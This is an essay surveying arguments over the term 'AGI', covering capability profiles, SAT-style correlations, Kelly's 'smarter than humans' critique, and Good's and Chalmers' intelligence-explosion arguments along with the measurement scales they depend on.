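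The answer would be different if we measured progress in hours of time horizon gained per month. That rate would double every 3.6 months even on a perfectly steady exponential trend, and Anthropic would cross its threshold several times a year. The policy could avoid this problem by using the time the company would have taken to build the same models without help from AI. This would be measured in months and need no unit of capability, though it would be hard to estimate.

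With the same change, part of the argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, still holds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher score on the index means more research labour, more labour means more total research effort, and more effort raises the score again. This seems to treat the index as an amount of something, but acceleration can be defined by research output alone. If AI doubles a laboratory's research output in six months and doubles it again in three, the loop is accelerating, whatever the models score on the index. Predicting the next doubling still depends on the scale, because it requires assuming that a simple relation between score and output will continue, and a relation that is simple on one scale may not be simple on another.

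## Dropping, loosening or keeping the term

Some researchers want to stop using the term "AGI", some want to keep it as a rough term, and some think it already fits current AI models. The drawbacks of each choice depend on whether people need the word to set research goals, write contracts or warn of danger.

### Dropping it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, partly because a shared word makes people think they agree. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very good program for placing adverts might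 meet the second definition but not the first.

They also warn of "generality debt". Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that make later work harder. Similarly, a developer who says that a system can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. Until the developer decides, nobody can test the system under normal operating conditions, because those conditions are undefined.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against simply defining AGI better. They say that people like the term because it promises one vision for the whole field, and that the hopes and fears attached to it would outlast any careful definition. Their argument is persuasive about research goals, but the unifying goal they suggest, if the field wants one, is to support and benefit human beings, which is even vaguer than AGI.

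Their argument doesn't show that general intelligence is unreal. A doctor can believe in general fitness and still give a patient a specific goal, such as climbing the stairs without resting.

A capability profile could replace the term when we describe a particular machine. We would lose no information about the abilities on the list, since we can calculate an average from the separate scores. But a profile covers only the abilities someone thought to include, whereas a model's overall level helps us guess how it will do on other tasks, as Zhu found with the hidden benchmarks. A regulator who watched only a list of known dangers could miss a new one.

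### Loosening it

4gravitons agrees with Vallor that general intelligence is a mirage as a scientific goal, but thinks that AGI makes sense as a product, like a word processor. Processing words involves several abilities. Typewriters already handled some of it, and we still pay people to write. But we all know roughly what a word processor is, and it does work that once took large numbers of specialised office workers. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

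So the term could be useful, like "weed", without naming anything in nature. But whether a machine counts as AGI would depend on prices, so a machine could become AGI without learning to do anything new if electricity became much cheaper.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a broader case for fuzzy words in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He calls concepts "bundles of useful correlations". "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. We use one word for all of these because the results nearly always go together. If Tyson boxes better than Arnold Schwarzenegger but lifts less, the question of which man is stronger has no definite answer. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or winning fights, we should give up the word.

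Alexander thinks "intelligence" passes this test, because scores on the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands (0.76). Mental tests on average correlate less closely than the two SAT sections, so the comparison overstates the case for intelligence. But the principle is a sound way to check whether a word is still useful. Ilić and Gignac's benchmark scores correlated about as closely as the two SAT sections, so "more capable" is a useful phrase for comparing AI models.

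Alexander also argues that believing in general intelligence has proved useful. Critics used to compare this belief to thinking that a car is made of horsepower, so engineers could ignore pistons. But OpenAI built bigger networks, trained them on more text, and got models that use language extremely well. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "Bitter Lesson", that more computing power and data beat clever attempts to program understanding by hand. These results are good evidence for a general method of learning, but they don't show whether a model trained this way has one general ability or many trained together.

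The term is least useful for the question people ask most often, whether AI has reached the human level. The abilities of a model like GPT-5 are so uneven that whether it matches a person depends on which abilities are compared. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

That answer works in conversation but not in a contract. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on human psychology or on learning new skills. Under economic definitions, it couldn't be judged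 without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and newer models might satisfy more of the definitions. But the definitions concern different things, so better evidence about AI won't necessarily make them agree. The expert panel that must verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI will need to know which one to apply. An accountant can check the $100 billion threshold, though it may have little to do with intelligence.

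### Keeping it

Chen and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean strong performance across many domains, such as maths, language and practical reasoning, with people as the standard for how much is enough. They don't think the definition needs a sharp threshold, and they are right, since we can call someone tall without setting a minimum height.

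They also think critics demand things of machines that they don't demand of people, such as never making mistakes. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for their university, reports that they sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They credit the leading models with the first two, and few people reach the third. In a separate study at the same university, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time.

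In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply that Nature published in shorter form, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that this lowers the bar. They say AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, which high benchmark scores don't prove. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

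Some of their other evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. The news study does show how a good score can hide a difference in judgment, but it isn't enough to show that models lack general intelligence, since plenty of people are overconfident too.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more basic problem in the comments at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues say that we infer intelligence in other people from their behaviour, so we should do the same for machines. Maudlin replies that what we can infer from behaviour depends on what else we know. A quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit in a shop is real, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

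Maudlin is right that giving people and machines the same test isn't always fair, as the task of repeating digits shows. This is a reason to test machines more widely, not to conclude that they lack general intelligence. Testers can give a model thousands of new tasks, more than any person would sit through. But anyone who keeps the term for machines has to give up some of the inferences it supports for people.

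Other critics say behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers build these systems to produce text that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat such text as a sign of thought. This is a fair objection to judging a machine by its conversation, but a weaker one to tests of programming, because, as Salvaggio accepts, code either runs or doesn't. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that the known mechanism that generates a model's text is enough to explain its behaviour, so we needn't infer intelligence. By the same reasoning, we needn't infer intelligence in people once neuroscientists can explain their behaviour from the workings of neurons.

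### "Smarter than humans"

Many forecasts and warnings say that AI will become smarter than people. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability.

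Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to size in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof dated 1 April. They ask whether "human-level largeness" means human height, weight or volume, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since nobody can say which, they conclude that machines will never be larger than people.

The joke works because a lorry is larger than a person on all the ordinary measures. A lamp post is taller but thinner, so whether it is larger depends on which measure we care about. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses baseball to make the same point against Kelly. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all three, so the author can call them better centre fielders without deciding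 how much each skill counts.

The same goes for AI. A machine that is ahead of people on every ability that matters is ahead under any weighting. Similarly, the weakest of the three systems scored on language, vision and planning came last whatever the weights. We only need to rank machines and people on each ability to draw this conclusion.

Kelly argues that a machine that does everything can't match specialised ones, and so predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". But a general AI could be worse than specialised AIs at every task and still be better than people at all of them.

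Many warnings about AI don't depend on it being better than people at everything. A machine that was better than any person at breaking into computers would be dangerous even if some animals were better at remembering where they had stored food. If people were still ahead at some abilities that mattered, whether AI was "smarter than humans" would depend on how much weight each ability was given, so it would be clearer to name the abilities in which AI was ahead.

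### An intelligence explosion without a single scale

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in steps, each assuming that nothing such as a war or a ban gets in the way:

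1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The first two steps can be true without a single scale of intelligence, because an AI could match or surpass people on every ability that matters. The third compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs a scale with equal units. Suppose four generations of AI score 100, 200, 400 and 800, doubling each time. On another scale, the same machines could score 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, with each gain half the one before. The order is the same on both scales, but intelligence seems to explode on the first and level off on the second.

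Chalmers recognised that changing the scale could make the argument fail, and also that some people deny there is any such thing as general intelligence. So Chalmers offered a version that uses two narrower capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* could be programming ability, and *H* some kind of reasoning that we care about. This version assumes that:

- We can build a system with more *G* than we have.
- When a system has more *G*, the *G* of the best system it can build rises at least in proportion.
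- A large enough increase in *G* brings an increase in *H*.

If the first system has 1.1 times our *G*, each generation can have at least 1.1 times the *G* of the one before, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, *G* never rises more than about 21 percent above ours.

This argument doesn't require general intelligence, but "1.1 times as much" is meaningful only if *G* has a ratio scale. If we can only rank programmers, the second premise becomes the weaker claim that each system can build a better one. Endless improvements can then stay below a ceiling, as on the second scale above. One solution is to choose a *G* that has a unit, such as how fast a laboratory's AI systems can complete a fixed set of research projects.

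The third premise could fail if better programming didn't also improve other abilities. In the training experiments, maths practice improved some of a model's other skills and damaged others. But Chalmers points out that *G* need only correlate with the ability to build systems that have *H*. An AI that was good only at developing AI could train another system in biology, as human developers do. If abilities are separate, as in Burnham's contingent world, each would have to be developed separately, but an explosion could still spread from one ability to the next.

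The claims people make about future AI therefore need different things:

| Claim | What it needs | Without a single scale of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be better than people at hacking | an order for one ability | stands |
| AI will be better than people at everything that matters | an order for each ability | stands |
| AI will be smarter overall, though people keep some advantages | agreed weights | depends on the weights |
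| AI will double its own research speed | a unit of research speed | stands |
| AI will be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice | equal steps of intelligence | has no definite meaning |
| AI will become a thousand times as intelligent | a true zero as well | has no definite meaning |

A claim that stands in the table can still be false. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument but doubts that it would grow as the hypothesis predicts. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving steadily only because the industry put in far more money and labour, while the productivity of its research fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If AI research goes the same way, each generation of systems may be harder to improve on than the last.

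Alexander illustrates a "strength explosion" with a box of steroids whose lid is so tight that only a very strong person can open it. The idea makes sense even though "strength" is a fuzzy word, and Alexander claims only that the same is true of an intelligence explosion. How far such an explosion would go depends on how much harder, if at all, each box is to open than the last. Researchers can study the same question for AI by measuring how much work each improvement takes, without first agreeing on a unit of intelligence.
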